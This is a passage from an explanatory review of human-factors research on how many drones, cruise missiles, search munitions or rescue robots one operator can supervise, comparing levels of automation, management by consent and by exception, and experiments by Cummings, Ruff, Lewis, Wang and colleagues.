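Ground robots also tend to stop while they wait for help, whereas aircraft keep going. The robot described earlier drives for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. One operator can look after four of them in rotation, but each stands still for a quarter of the time, so on average only three are moving. Four drones that kept flying towards their targets while the operator typed in the next coordinates would all be making progress. Unlike a stopped robot, however, a drone heading the wrong way at 70 knots will be about 2 km further off after a minute.

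Neglect time depends more on a vehicle's altitude than on whether it flies or drives. A small drone flying between buildings can hit walls and may lose its radio link, so its neglect time could be closer to a ground robot's than to that of a drone at 6,000 feet.

### What remains for the operator

The pilots could have managed much larger teams if they had only had to steer. If typing in coordinates takes 20 seconds and the drone then flies for five minutes, fan-out is 300 ÷ 20 + 1, or 16. The typing time is a guess, but fan-out would still be 6 if it took a full minute. With two drones, the pilots were already missing a fifth of the bunkers because they also had to search the pictures, inspect the targets and watch the gauges.

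The measured figures at this step are low. In Olsen and Wood's study, users kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest robots moving. In Wickens and colleagues' study, one operator could manage two drones with a perfect autopilot if the mission could tolerate more missed bunkers. They did not test three drones, so the study does not show that two is the limit. Porat and colleagues found a similar limit of three for missions and cameras. All the comparisons of steering methods used simulated vehicles, and a comparison with a less demanding camera task might have given a higher number.

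Navigation was also easier for the drone pilots than it would be for many real operators. They received each destination in a message, and the autopilot could fly straight to it, so they never had to plan a route or change one while the other drone was circling a bunker.

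## How much is gained when the operator sets goals instead of routes?

In goal-based control, software plans the routes. In some systems, the operator adds a task such as "watch the bridge" to a list, and software also chooses which vehicle does it. Researchers call this task-based control, as opposed to vehicle-based control, in which the operator commands each vehicle individually.

Setting goals instead of routes changes the operator's job a good deal. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recalls flight-testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. His greatest challenge was the moment when a single keystroke ended his job as pilot and left him commanding an aircraft that flew itself. He found this harder than fixing errors at high speed.

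### Fewer requests, but longer ones

Suppose that under waypoint control a drone needs a new leg every 100 seconds, and each leg takes the operator 10 seconds to enter. Each drone then takes 60 seconds of her time in every 600. Under goal-based control, the drone might need a new goal only once in 600 seconds, but the operator might take 40 seconds to choose it, because she has to decide which job matters most and what can be left undone. If she had no other work and could attend to the drones for 420 of every 600 seconds, she could supervise ten drones instead of seven. The number of drones rises by less than half, even though each needs only a sixth as many decisions, because each decision takes four times as long.

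Longer decisions also make the other vehicles wait longer. If the operator is busy 60% of the time, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 7.5 seconds when each request takes 10 seconds, and 30 seconds when each takes 40. A drone circling over safe ground can wait half a minute, but one about to pass its target may not be able to.

The time per decision can also grow with the size of the team. The operator has to think about only one drone when setting its next waypoint, but she may have to compare all of them when deciding which should take a new task. At 2 seconds per drone, the comparison takes 16 seconds with eight drones and 32 seconds with sixteen. If a team twice as large also receives twice as many tasks, the total time spent comparing drones quadruples. Software that picks the drone avoids this increase unless the operator repeats the comparison to check its choice.

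### Three robots in a damaged building

In *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lewis and Scerri tested the same people with and without this kind of software. Each of the 14 participants used three simulated robots to look for victims in a damaged building littered with bricks, pipes and chairs. Mirrors and sheets of clear plastic made the camera pictures harder to interpret. Each participant spent 20 minutes in a manual mode and 20 in an automatic mode, and half started in each.

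In manual mode, each robot followed the volunteer's waypoints or joystick commands and then stopped. In automatic mode, each robot's software used laser scans to find unexplored places and plan a path to them. The robots shared these plans to avoid searching the same area twice. The volunteer could take over any robot, and its software planned a new path afterward. In both modes, she had to spot the victims in the pictures and mark them on a map.

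People found more victims and explored more of the building in automatic mode. The evidence is stronger for the explored area (p = 0.002) than for the victims (p = 0.044). Both p-values are from one-sided tests, which can only detect an improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for victims, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Automatic mode did not reduce the total time volunteers spent controlling the robots. They gave fewer movement commands each time they turned to a robot, and used the time they saved on routes to switch between robots more often and look at more pictures. Volunteers who switched more also found more victims, and switching accounted for almost half of the variation in how many they found. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequent switching let people see more of the building, because a moving robot soon passes anything its operator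 fails to notice.

The people who found the most victims gave a moderate number of movement commands, which suggests that intervening too much or too little hurt performance. Six of the 14 participants said they trusted the software and changed its plans only when they had time to spare, and they found more victims than the rest. Trust may have helped them, but people who handled the interface well also reported more trust, so skill could explain both the trust and the better results.

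Performance improved, but everyone had three robots, so the experiment does not show whether one operator could supervise more. Wang and colleagues also say they cannot credit the improvement to cooperation alone, because automatic mode also added path planning. Cooperation might matter more in a larger team, since the number of pairs that could search the same room rises from three with three robots to 28 with eight.

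### Redirecting missiles in flight

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) varied the number of vehicles, using simulated Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles. Older Tomahawks followed a course set before launch, but the Tactical Tomahawk can receive new target coordinates in flight. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* classifies the operator's work in this experiment as mission management alone, because software did all the flying and navigation.

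Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel with 8, 12 and 16 missiles. The controller had to monitor the missiles and redirect them when the combat situation changed, following orders and rules of engagement. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulator's two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed a "decision matrix", a table of the missiles that could still change target and the options for each.

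Deciding which missile to redirect takes much more effort than redirecting it. The controller has to consider whether the missile can reach the new target in time and whether the old target will still have enough missiles without it. If each target needs two missiles, for instance, redirecting the nearest one may leave its original target with only one.

The second screen also had a chat window where superiors asked questions, such as how many targets had fewer missiles than they required. The controller's reply time indicated her spare attention, and the accuracy of her replies indicated her situation awareness. A separate score for the main task combined the speed and accuracy of her retargeting decisions.

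Performance was steady with 8 and 12 missiles. With 16, it dropped significantly on three separate objective measures, and situation awareness also fell. This direct test of capacity put it at 12 missiles, though the true limit could be as high as 15, because the experiment did not test 13, 14 or 15. Cummings and Guerlain also found support for the 70% limit on busy time used in the attention budget.

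Similarly, air traffic controllers perform worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The comparison is apt because a controller tells an aircraft where to go and leaves the flying to someone else, although that person is a trained pilot who can question a bad instruction.

The figure of twelve is better read as a result for one display and one group of people than as a general limit for goal-based control. *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (Jones and Guerlain, 2004) tested 42 university students with the same three numbers of missiles, with and without the matrix. The matrix was useful, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. This may be because the students worked differently from Navy personnel.

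The drop in situation awareness is also uncertain. Cummings reported on what appear to be the same 42 Navy personnel and found no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. She suspected that the questions were too insensitive to detect a change, or that the chat window was making some people lose track of the missiles.

Many controllers kept answering chat questions while an urgent retargeting problem waited, although they had been told repeatedly that chat was their least important task. Cummings labelled people "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after a retargeting alert. Chatty controllers tended to score lower overall, but the correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. Chat was a primary means of communication between Navy ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so a real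 controller would probably face the same distraction.

### Why one-way weapons flatter the number

A missile doesn't return, so it needs less attention from its operator than a drone does. Nobody has to save fuel for a trip back, find it a safe route home or land it. If the operator ignores it, it usually continues to its original target, which may be what the mission requires. Its neglect time can therefore be as long as its flight. A drone that has finished watching one bridge needs another task or an order to return.

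A group of missiles also shrinks during the mission. Suppose a ship launches twelve at once, and one reaches its target every five minutes until the last arrives after an hour. The operator starts with twelve but has only 6.5 in the air on average. An operator running a patrol of twelve drones, each replaced when it lands, supervises twelve throughout.

Short flights leave less time for plans to change. If new orders arrive once an hour, a weapon with a 15-minute flight has about a one-in-four chance of needing a new target, while a drone on a four-hour patrol will need new instructions about four times. High speed shortens the flight, so each weapon needs fewer changes, but the operator also has less time to make each one. Higher speed therefore raises the number of weapons one operator can supervise only when most of them can finish their flights without a change of plan.

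The simulated missile controllers had another advantage over most drone operators. Their targets were already on the map, so they did not have to search camera images for them.

In 2004 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational weapons testing, reported that the real Tactical Tomahawk weapon system was neither effective nor suitable for the full range of work after launch. It needed more communications bandwidth and better operator training and documentation. The Navy still recommended introducing it, but with limits on how crews used it until follow-on tests verified the improvements. A ship without enough bandwidth might be unable to send new orders to twelve missiles even if its controller could decide on them in time.

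### Eight munitions, on several assumptions

A wide-area search munition also flies one way, but it looks for its own target. *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a cross between a drone and a munition. It could also scout, check battle damage or relay radio messages.

The first of these weapons was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. According to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009), it had a small jet engine that could run for up to 30 minutes, a laser radar and software to recognise targets. The original version worked alone, flying a preset search pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, described a test flight in Florida with an operator in the loop, in an account carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The weapon covered more than 40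 nautical miles in 15 minutes, an average of over 160 knots, more than twice the speed of the simulated drones that student pilots flew in the autopilot experiments.

Lewis and colleagues proposed that one operator could effectively control up to eight such munitions by giving them only high-level goals. *Automation Architecture* calls the work behind this figure a demonstration and uses the word "posit" for the conclusion. The figure of eight is therefore less well supported than the figure of twelve for Tomahawks, for which Cummings and Guerlain compared different team sizes and found a drop in performance.

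The proposal also assumed that the munitions would detect targets and decide among themselves which should act, without human help. In 2007 *Automation Architecture* noted that these capabilities were not yet operational. LOCAAS prototypes did carry recognition software, but a successful test flight doesn't show that an operator could stop checking its results in combat. If the operator had to confirm every target from an image, she would be doing work that the estimate of eight assumed software would do.

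Coordination software could handle far larger groups in simulation. Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004), in *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, illustrated their method with 200 munitions that found and destroyed ground targets in support of a crewed aircraft. This result gives no estimate of how many munitions a person could supervise.

CODE, a later DARPA programme, demonstrated cooperation between reusable aircraft under a single mission commander. *GURU* reports that CODE's trials included periods without communications or GPS. Aircraft that keep working under those conditions can have a very long neglect time. But while the radio link is down, the commander cannot see what they are doing or stop them, so she is not supervising them in any practical sense.

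### Checking the software's plan

When software proposes both the routes and the assignments, the operator's main job may be to review plans, and her workload then depends heavily on how often a new plan appears. If she needs 15 seconds to check each plan, a new one every 30 seconds takes up half her time and one every 45 seconds takes up a third, whether it covers four vehicles or eight. Plans for more vehicles would probably take longer to check, but requesting fewer plans can still free a lot of time.

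In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) had each operator supervise a network of different kinds of vehicle. Operators could adjust how often the system prompted them to view a new plan, and most did. Less frequent prompts, however, may leave the vehicles following an outdated plan for longer.

Reviewing plans takes even longer when the software ranks them differently than the operator would. It usually ranks them by a formula called an objective function, which might add up fuel, delay and missed targets. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such formulas typically include only the factors their designers thought of, with fixed weights. If a commander suddenly cares more about a bridge than about fuel,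 the software may keep proposing plans that save fuel. Clare and colleagues examined ways for the operator to adjust the formula, which could spare her from correcting the same fault repeatedly.

*Automation Architecture* reviews experiments by Ruff and colleagues (2002 and 2004) in which people controlled up to four drones. Higher levels of automation made performance worse. Management by consent, where the software acts only if the operator approves, gave better performance, situation awareness and trust than management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects. With only four drones, people probably had time to consider each proposal, so the result may not carry over to twelve.

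The same review describes work by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) on uncrewed combat aircraft whose software proposed both targets and routes. The operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. They tested four, six and eight aircraft in increasingly complex settings, but limited their final design to four. In one experiment, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, which led to more attacks on non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

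An operator who approves every plan without reading it could nominally supervise a very large team, so any capacity figure for this kind of control needs a limit on wrong approvals as part of the mission standard. Suppose the software is wrong once in 50 proposals and each aircraft sends one proposal every five minutes. Eight aircraft would send 96 proposals an hour, about two of them wrong, and the operator would have to catch both among about 94 that were safe to approve.

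## Does the number level off as automation increases?

The results so far range from one or two vehicles for pilots who steer by hand to twelve for controllers of missiles that fly themselves. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and Mitchell compared nine such results to look for a trend. The number of vehicles rose with automation, but several of the results were four or five, and higher numbers appeared only where operators did little or no navigating.

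### Nine results side by side

From each study, Cummings and colleagues took the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively. They then rated each control loop's automation on their shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Eight of the nine results concern uncrewed vehicles. The ninth comes from Hilburn and colleagues (1997), who studied air traffic controllers. Cummings and colleagues included it because the work is also supervisory, but gave it no mission entry because a controller's main concern is safe navigation.

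In this table, "software alone" means that the operator takes no part in the decision.

| Study | Navigation | Mission management | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, no aids | No help | No help | 1 |
| Dixon and colleagues, autopilot | Consent | No help | 2 |
| Dixon and colleagues, alerts | No help | Consent | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | Consent to exception | Consent | 4 |
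| Dunlap and colleagues | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Cummings and colleagues, combat aircraft | Consent | Short list of options to consent | 5 |
| Lewis and colleagues, search munitions | Software alone | Consent to exception | 8 |
| Hilburn and colleagues, air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Cummings and Guerlain, missiles | Software alone | Consent | 12 |

Motion control has the highest automation rating in all nine cases, meaning that software handles it alone. (For the air traffic controllers, a pilot takes the place of the software.) The researchers had automated this loop without discussing it, and Cummings and colleagues conclude that one person can run several vehicles only with some form of autopilot. They regard the remaining obstacle as cultural, because every military drone could already fly on autopilot but some organisations still insisted that a person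 "fly" it.

They see the studies that combined some automated navigation with management by consent in the mission loop as converging on four to five vehicles. They attribute the next increase, to between eight and twelve vehicles, to management by exception in either the mission loop or the navigation loop.

### Exception or navigation?

That explanation only partly fits the table. The missile study reached twelve vehicles with management by consent in the mission loop, while the studies by Ruff and Dunlap reached at most four at the same level. The missile study's navigation went beyond management by exception, because the missiles steered to their targets without operator input. But Ruff's study used management by exception for some of its navigation, and its maximum was still four. Only the air traffic result clearly pairs management by exception with a high number.

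The three results above five all involve highly automated navigation. Excluding air traffic control, which has no mission loop, the other eight results fit into a small grid.

| | No help with mission management | Some help with mission management |
|---|---|---|
| No help with navigation | 1 | 2 |
| Operator approves or vetoes routes | 2 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Software alone handles navigation | No study | 8, 12 |

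Automated help with either loop raised the number of vehicles per operator from one to two, and help with both raised it to four or five. These figures are rough, but they show no plateau, because the number rises with each added step. In the three studies in the middle row that reached four or five, operators had almost the same amount of automation, so the agreement between these studies shows only that similar systems produced similar numbers.

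The most informative cell to fill would be the empty one, where operators have fully automatic navigation but do all the mission work unaided. Their results would show how many vehicles one operator can supervise when only navigation is automated. In the invented attention budget, that number was eight when the judgment work took 40 seconds per vehicle and two when it took 200.

The type of mission also changes between the rows of the grid. The missiles and search munitions fly one way, which Cummings and colleagues cite as a reason for the high numbers. The rise from five to eight or twelve could therefore come from the software, the one-way mission or both. Separating the two causes would require running the missiles' software on drones that fly home.

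### How firm are the numbers?

Three of the nine maximums are the largest number of vehicles that the researchers tried. Dixon and colleagues stopped at two drones, and Ruff and colleagues stopped at four. Dunlap and colleagues chose their maximum of four as the limit for their final design.

*Automation Architecture* cites two sources for its estimate of five: a cost model and a paper then in press, apparently Cummings and Mitchell's analysis of waiting times, which used an experiment with four aircraft. The three values clustered at four to five are therefore an experimental ceiling, a design choice and a prediction, which together are much weaker evidence than three independent searches for a limit would have been.

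Cummings and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison. They assigned the automation levels afterwards, to studies designed to answer other questions, and in many of the simulations the level was not fixed. Every result came from a simulator. All the studies except the air traffic study involved only one kind of vehicle, and the comparison does not cover operators who work as part of a larger team. They present the table as an approximate trend and do not claim a particular maximum for any level of automation.

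They also point out that the studies had no common standard of performance. Expert observers generally decided whether an operator had done well enough. In the autopilot experiment described earlier, student pilots found 92% of the bunkers with one drone and 79% with two. Their capacity would be two if an observer required 75%, but one if the observer required 85%. The choice of required score changes the capacity by as much as the autopilot does in the table.

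### Changing only the automation

A better test keeps the vehicles and the mission the same and changes only the software. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper did this in a 2002 experiment that compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, using decision aids that were right either every time or 95% of the time. People handling up to four aircraft did best under management by consent. When the system was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but it fell less when people took an active part in planning.

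*Automation Architecture* also cites a 2004 paper by Ruff and colleagues in favour of consent, but that paper does not support the conclusion. In the two experiments it describes, consent and exception gave nearly the same results (in Vincenzi's conference proceedings, *HPSAA II [Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation] Technology Conference*).

In the first of these, people supervised two or four aircraft. They checked whether software had marked the right objects in images from the aircraft, with 34 images per mission for two aircraft and 66 for four. They also accepted or rejected 16 proposed route changes, watched a status light and responded to unidentified aircraft. With four aircraft, they were slower at the images, the routes and the status light, and the aircraft spent more time in dangerous areas. Less reliable software led to more errors and fewer completed images.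 The choice between management by consent and management by exception made little difference, because people under management by exception usually answered before the software acted. They averaged 12 seconds per image under both.

In Ruff and colleagues' second experiment, which used shorter time limits, 16 people supervised four aircraft. Under management by exception, they had either 40 or 15 seconds to deal with an image before the software went ahead. The software completed only 12.4% of the images by itself with the 15-second limit and 1% with the 40-second limit. People worked faster under management by exception when the limit was short, trying to act before the software did, and they rated that combination as more work. Management by exception saves the operator time only if she is willing to let some proposals go through unexamined, and these participants were mostly unwilling to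 do so.

Four aircraft may already have been close to the operator's limit in this task. The first experiment had 66 images and 16 route changes. If the second had the same number, then at the reported averages of 11.7 seconds per image and 7.2 seconds per route change, they would have taken about 887 seconds of a 960-second mission. This is 92% of the time, well above the 70% at which performance tends to drop. The true share was probably lower, since the 11.7 seconds may include time when the operator was still finishing something else.

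### Four aircraft and four kinds of help

Mitchell and Cummings's experiment with four strike aircraft, the source of the waiting times described earlier, gave a result more favourable to management by exception. Each aircraft had to arrive at its targets on time, arm its weapon and fire within a short window. For some targets it also had to check the damage afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues gave each operator one of four displays:

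- The table display listed arrival times and deadlines as text.
- The timeline display showed the same information as coloured bars.
- The warning display highlighted periods on the timeline when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested postponing a target's deadline.
- The exception display used the plain timeline, but the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it. She had up to 30 seconds to do so.

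Each operator flew two 30-minute missions with 19 targets each. The quiet mission had seven unexpected changes, such as a new target or an aircraft that had to return to base. The busy one had 13, sometimes two or three within a minute. Operators scored points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage, and lost points for hitting the wrong ones, flying through dangerous areas or returning late.

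In the quiet mission, scores did not differ significantly between the displays. In the busy mission, people with the exception display scored significantly higher than those with the warning display (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than those with the table or the plain timeline. Across both missions, the display had a marginal effect on scores (p = 0.076), while the number of changes had a clear effect (p = 0.001).

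Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, state that operators in the busy mission did significantly worse with the warning display than with any of the other three. The tests in the 2005 report support only the comparison with the exception display. Only three people used each display, so a single weak operator could account for much of the difference.

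The exception display also produced the least total waiting, partly because the software fired as soon as its conditions were met, so an operator who forgot to press the button could not keep an aircraft waiting over a target. The situation awareness ratings have the same problem, because observers based them on four signs that included how long aircraft waited at targets and how many targets the operator missed through inattention. Software that fires by itself should improve both, even if the operator knows no more than before.

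The two accounts of the experiment also differ on how the researchers measured awareness. Mitchell and colleagues write that they dropped the questions sent through a chat window because the answers did not match the observers' ratings. The later paper says that what appear to be the same results came from those questions.

How quickly operators answered the chat questions may be the measure most relevant to how many vehicles they could supervise, because it indicates how much attention they had to spare. Operators with the exception display answered as slowly as those with the text table, and more slowly than those with the other two displays. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators with the exception display had to work harder to keep track of a mission they were not carrying out themselves. If so, a good score with four aircraft does not mean these operators could have supervised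 a fifth.

Operators also destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busy mission, by letting an attack go ahead after an order had cancelled it. This happened more often with the table and exception displays, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be significant. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias in operators who used the exception display. They doubt that management by exception is acceptable for releasing weapons, even if it raises the overall score. They think it suits reconnaissance better, because a wrong action there does less harm.

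### How a helpful warning added work

The warning display did worst because it drew operators into asking to postpone targets' deadlines, which they had little time to do. A request was nearly certain to be approved 15 minutes before the deadline but had almost no chance just before it. The designers meant operators to make these requests sparingly. In the busy mission, operators with the warning display made more of them than anyone else, and often kept asking until the last moment while other aircraft waited.

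Postponing a target also changed the aircraft's arrival times at later targets. The software's suggestion always removed the highlighted clash, but sometimes created another later in the schedule. An operator who followed several suggestions in a row could therefore end up with a worse schedule than she started with.

The warnings also became less reliable further ahead. A clash predicted within the next five minutes was very likely to happen, while one predicted 10 or 15 minutes ahead might disappear because of some other change. Under pressure, operators treated all predicted clashes as equally likely and tried to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. Operators with the text table could not easily see distant clashes, so they dealt with immediate problems, which served them better.

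With the warnings, aircraft spent less time in a degraded state while the operator worked out and entered a command than they did with the table or the plain timeline. But in the busy mission, they spent more time waiting while she was occupied elsewhere. For example, if an aid saves 20 seconds of planning but prompts three requests to move a deadline, each taking 15 seconds, the operator loses 25 seconds overall.

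### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "consent" means. In Ruff's experiments, the software presented a nearly finished answer, such as an image with the targets already marked, and the operator accepted, corrected or rejected it. Mitchell and colleagues treat their warning display as the closest match to management by consent, but it showed a possible problem in a schedule and left the operator to negotiate a solution. The two systems rank similarly on an automation scale, but the operator does quite different work in each. The nine-row comparison has the same problem because it relies on that scale to compare studies.

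Tempo also matters, and its effect depends on what each request involves as well as how many there are. The strike operators faced an unexpected change about every four minutes in the quiet mission and about every two in the busy one. Ruff's operators had many more requests, but most took a few seconds and had no effect on the next. A change to a strike schedule could affect every later target on the aircraft's route, so a second change might arrive before the operator had finished revising the schedule after the first.

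The faster rate of replanning lowered scores and increased total waiting with the same four aircraft. Queueing also made up a larger share of all waiting, 11% compared with 5%. Capacity can therefore fall without any change in the vehicles or the software, and tests run only on quiet days will overstate it. Clare and colleagues let operators reduce how often the software prompted them to review a plan, which addresses part of this problem but cannot reduce the number of new threats or cancelled targets.

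The software in the experiments also differed in reliability. The strike software fired exactly when the plan's conditions were met, so the operator could rely on it to carry out the plan but had to make sure the plan was still right. Ruff's software could mark the wrong objects, so people had a reason to inspect each image before time ran out.

Prabhala and Gallimore (2004) used a much less reliable aid in *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*. Twelve people each supervised three simulated aircraft and identified targets either by themselves, with an aid that was always on, or with one they could switch on and off. When the aid was right only half the time, people correctly identified about 90% of targets without it, 86% with it always on and 96% when they could choose.

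Prabhala and Gallimore's figures do not fit well with their suggestion that people trusted the aid too much when it was always on. In that condition, people were right 86% of the time when the aid was right and 85% when it was wrong. Had they been copying it, they would have done much worse when it was wrong. The aid may instead have taken up attention without giving useful information. When people could turn the aid on and off, their accuracy was about 96% in both states, so its identifications do not explain the improvement. Having that control may have helped, but so may practice, since Prabhala and Gallimore do not give the order of the tests.

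Operators also need time to check what the automation suggests. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which people supervised one or three aircraft with three levels of automation for route planning. They took longer over the routes when automation was high, because they spent time verifying the imperfect aid's suggestions. If an operator can plan a route by hand in 30 seconds but needs 40 seconds to check that a suggested route is safe, the aid slows her down even if it produces the route instantly. As a remedy, Ruff and Calhoun propose a display that shows the reasons for a suggestion.

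In further experiments, people first divided new tasks among several aircraft and then planned the routes. Each of these jobs had either a low or a high level of automation. People finished both jobs faster when the levels matched. Ruff and Calhoun think that with mixed levels, operators lost track of what the software was doing and what it was leaving to them. Automating one more task can therefore slow the operator down on a related task. Participants in the first of these experiments reported fairly low workload, but people again did better with matching levels when the experiment was repeated with harder and more frequent tasks.

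None of these experiments increased the number of aircraft under each kind of automation until performance failed, so they cannot show whether capacity stays at four or five as automation increases. They can show whether a software change helps or hurts people supervising a given number of aircraft, and they show several ways added automation can fail to raise capacity.

### A plateau or a fall

A plateau is a leveling off in capacity as engineers add automation. Mission performance can also fall when the automation stays the same but the operator supervises more vehicles. The cost model behind the figure of five predicts this, with the best results at two to four aircraft and significantly worse results beyond about five.

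*Automation Architecture* used simulated annealing, an optimisation method that tries many random changes to a solution and gradually becomes stricter about accepting worse ones. It plotted one curve of total mission cost for a theoretically perfect operator and another for a realistic one who decides inefficiently, has communication problems and gets overloaded.

The best team size depends on the mission. An extra aircraft is more useful when there are more targets to cover, but it must do more to justify its flight when fuel costs are higher. The model therefore does not establish a general limit on human attention or provide evidence that the limit would stay at five with better software.

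Output can level off while the score falls. Suppose, for example, that flying each aircraft deducts 4 points, each target hit earns 10, and the operator can guide five aircraft to one target each.

| Team | Targets hit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five aircraft, all guided | 5 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Ten aircraft, five guided and five left circling | 5 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Ten aircraft, attention spread over all of them | 3 | 30 − 40 = −10 |

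An operator who ignores the extra aircraft hits as many targets as before, but those aircraft add to the mission's fuel costs. If she tries to attend to all ten aircraft, she gets to some too late and hits fewer targets than she would with five. In Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, output similarly levelled off beyond six robots while losses increased.

Operators in the strike experiment coped in both ways. According to Cummings and Mitchell, one overloaded operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep all four going, left one circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed, and missed six targets. He eventually sent two aircraft home, but the mission had already suffered badly. These are only two people, and their workload came from a burst of changes, not from extra aircraft. Still, a command that sends an aircraft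 to a safe holding area or back to base with a single click could help an operator keep the others on schedule if she uses it early enough.

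## What limits the operator once vehicles steer themselves?

None of the nine studies compared in *Automation Architecture* had software do all the navigating while the operator did all the mission work unaided. Wang, Hsu and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University came close to testing that combination with simulated rescue robots. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (2010), they split the job of searching a building into two parts to find out which one limits how many robots an operator can run.

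The robots moved through a maze-like hall full of chairs, desks, cabinets and bricks, with victims spread evenly across it. In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara describe a screen with small live pictures along the top, one per robot. The operator clicked on a picture to enlarge it, aimed that robot's camera and set waypoints on a map that the robots built from laser scans. To record a victim, she had to find the robot on the map, work out which way it and its camera were facing, match landmarks in the picture to the map and mark the victim's position.

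### Splitting the search in two

The experiment had 45 paid participants, 15 in each of three groups. Every participant worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

- The whole-task group set the waypoints, watched the cameras and marked the victims.
- The exploration group had the same controls but only had to explore as much of the building as possible.
- The search-only group aimed the cameras and marked victims while the robots followed recorded paths.

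Suppose the whole-task results stop improving at eight robots. If the exploration results also stop improving at eight while the search-only results keep rising, exploration is limiting the whole task and is the part to automate. If both parts stop improving at the same team size, the experiment gives no reason to automate one before the other.

The comparison is fair only if the robots travel in much the same way for all three groups, so the choice of recorded paths was difficult. Robots steered by software would have covered more ground because they would hardly ever have stopped. Paths from the whole-task group would have paused wherever someone had found a victim, revealing the victims' locations. The researchers therefore picked one typical path from the exploration group for each team size and let the search-only group pause a robot to mark a victim. But all 15 people followed the same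 path at each team size, so an unusually good or bad path would have affected all their results.

### Under waypoint control, navigation was the limit

The whole-task group did best with eight robots. *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks*, by Lewis, Wang and colleagues, gives the average number of victims found, because they reused this group as the comparison for a later experiment.

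| Robots | Victims found | Victims found per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 0.39 |

*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports that operators found 26% fewer victims per robot with eight robots than with four, and no more victims in total with twelve than with four. The area they explored also peaked at eight robots, though less sharply. Their workload rose with each increase in team size.

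The exploration group covered roughly the same area as the whole-task group and reported a similar workload. The search-only group had a lower workload and, with twelve robots, found about twice as many victims as the whole-task group (which implies nine or ten victims). Only exploration scaled like the whole task, so Wang and colleagues conclude that navigation limited the operators.

The exploration group did not cover more ground, which is odd because people with no victims to look for should have had more time to set waypoints. Perhaps the whole-task group put navigation first, as a pilot has to put flying first, and searched in whatever time was left. That would also explain why they found so few victims with twelve robots. The robots took both groups through about the same amount of the building, but the whole-task group had less time to look at the pictures.

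This result applies to people who set waypoints for ground robots in a cluttered building, where routes are short and a robot stops when it finishes its route. It does not show that navigation limits operators in general. In the experiment with two drones, pilots with an autopilot had almost no navigation to do but still missed a fifth of the bunkers.

### Two people and 24 robots

The search-only group marked victims more accurately than the whole-task group, but both groups became less accurate as their robot teams grew. Operators had more viewpoints to keep track of with twelve robots than with four, although the building and its victims were no harder to interpret.

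The next experiment replaced the recorded paths with software that planned routes during the search. It used 60 two-person teams, with 24 robots per team. In half the teams, each person had 12 robots, while in the other half both people shared all 24. Within each half, 15 teams set waypoints by hand and 15 had automatic path planning.

As in the earlier test with three robots, the robots planned paths from laser scans and shared their plans. The software estimated how much new information each reachable place would provide, counting less for places near another robot's planned path, and then searched for the route with the highest total estimate. People could still drive a robot that got stuck.

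*Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, by Wang, Lewis and Chien, gives these averages for the 30 teams that shared their robots.

| | Waypoints set by hand | Automatic paths |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored, in square metres | 639 | 730 |
| Error in marking victims, in metres | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Times a victim left the picture unmarked | 43 | 70 |
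| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 | 31 |

Automatic paths helped mainly by keeping the robots moving. In the teams that set waypoints by hand, about four of the 24 robots never received an order and nearly eight received only one set of waypoints. (Wang and colleagues give lower figures elsewhere in the paper, which add up to about nine neglected robots instead of twelve.) The two people in each team were therefore giving regular attention to only about 12 to 15 of their 24 robots.

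The teams that shared their robots found about the same number of victims per square metre with or without automatic paths, so their whole gain came from searching a larger area. With automatic paths, the teams that divided the robots searched about the same area but found 22% more victims per square metre. Across all 60 teams, the difference in area was not statistically significant.

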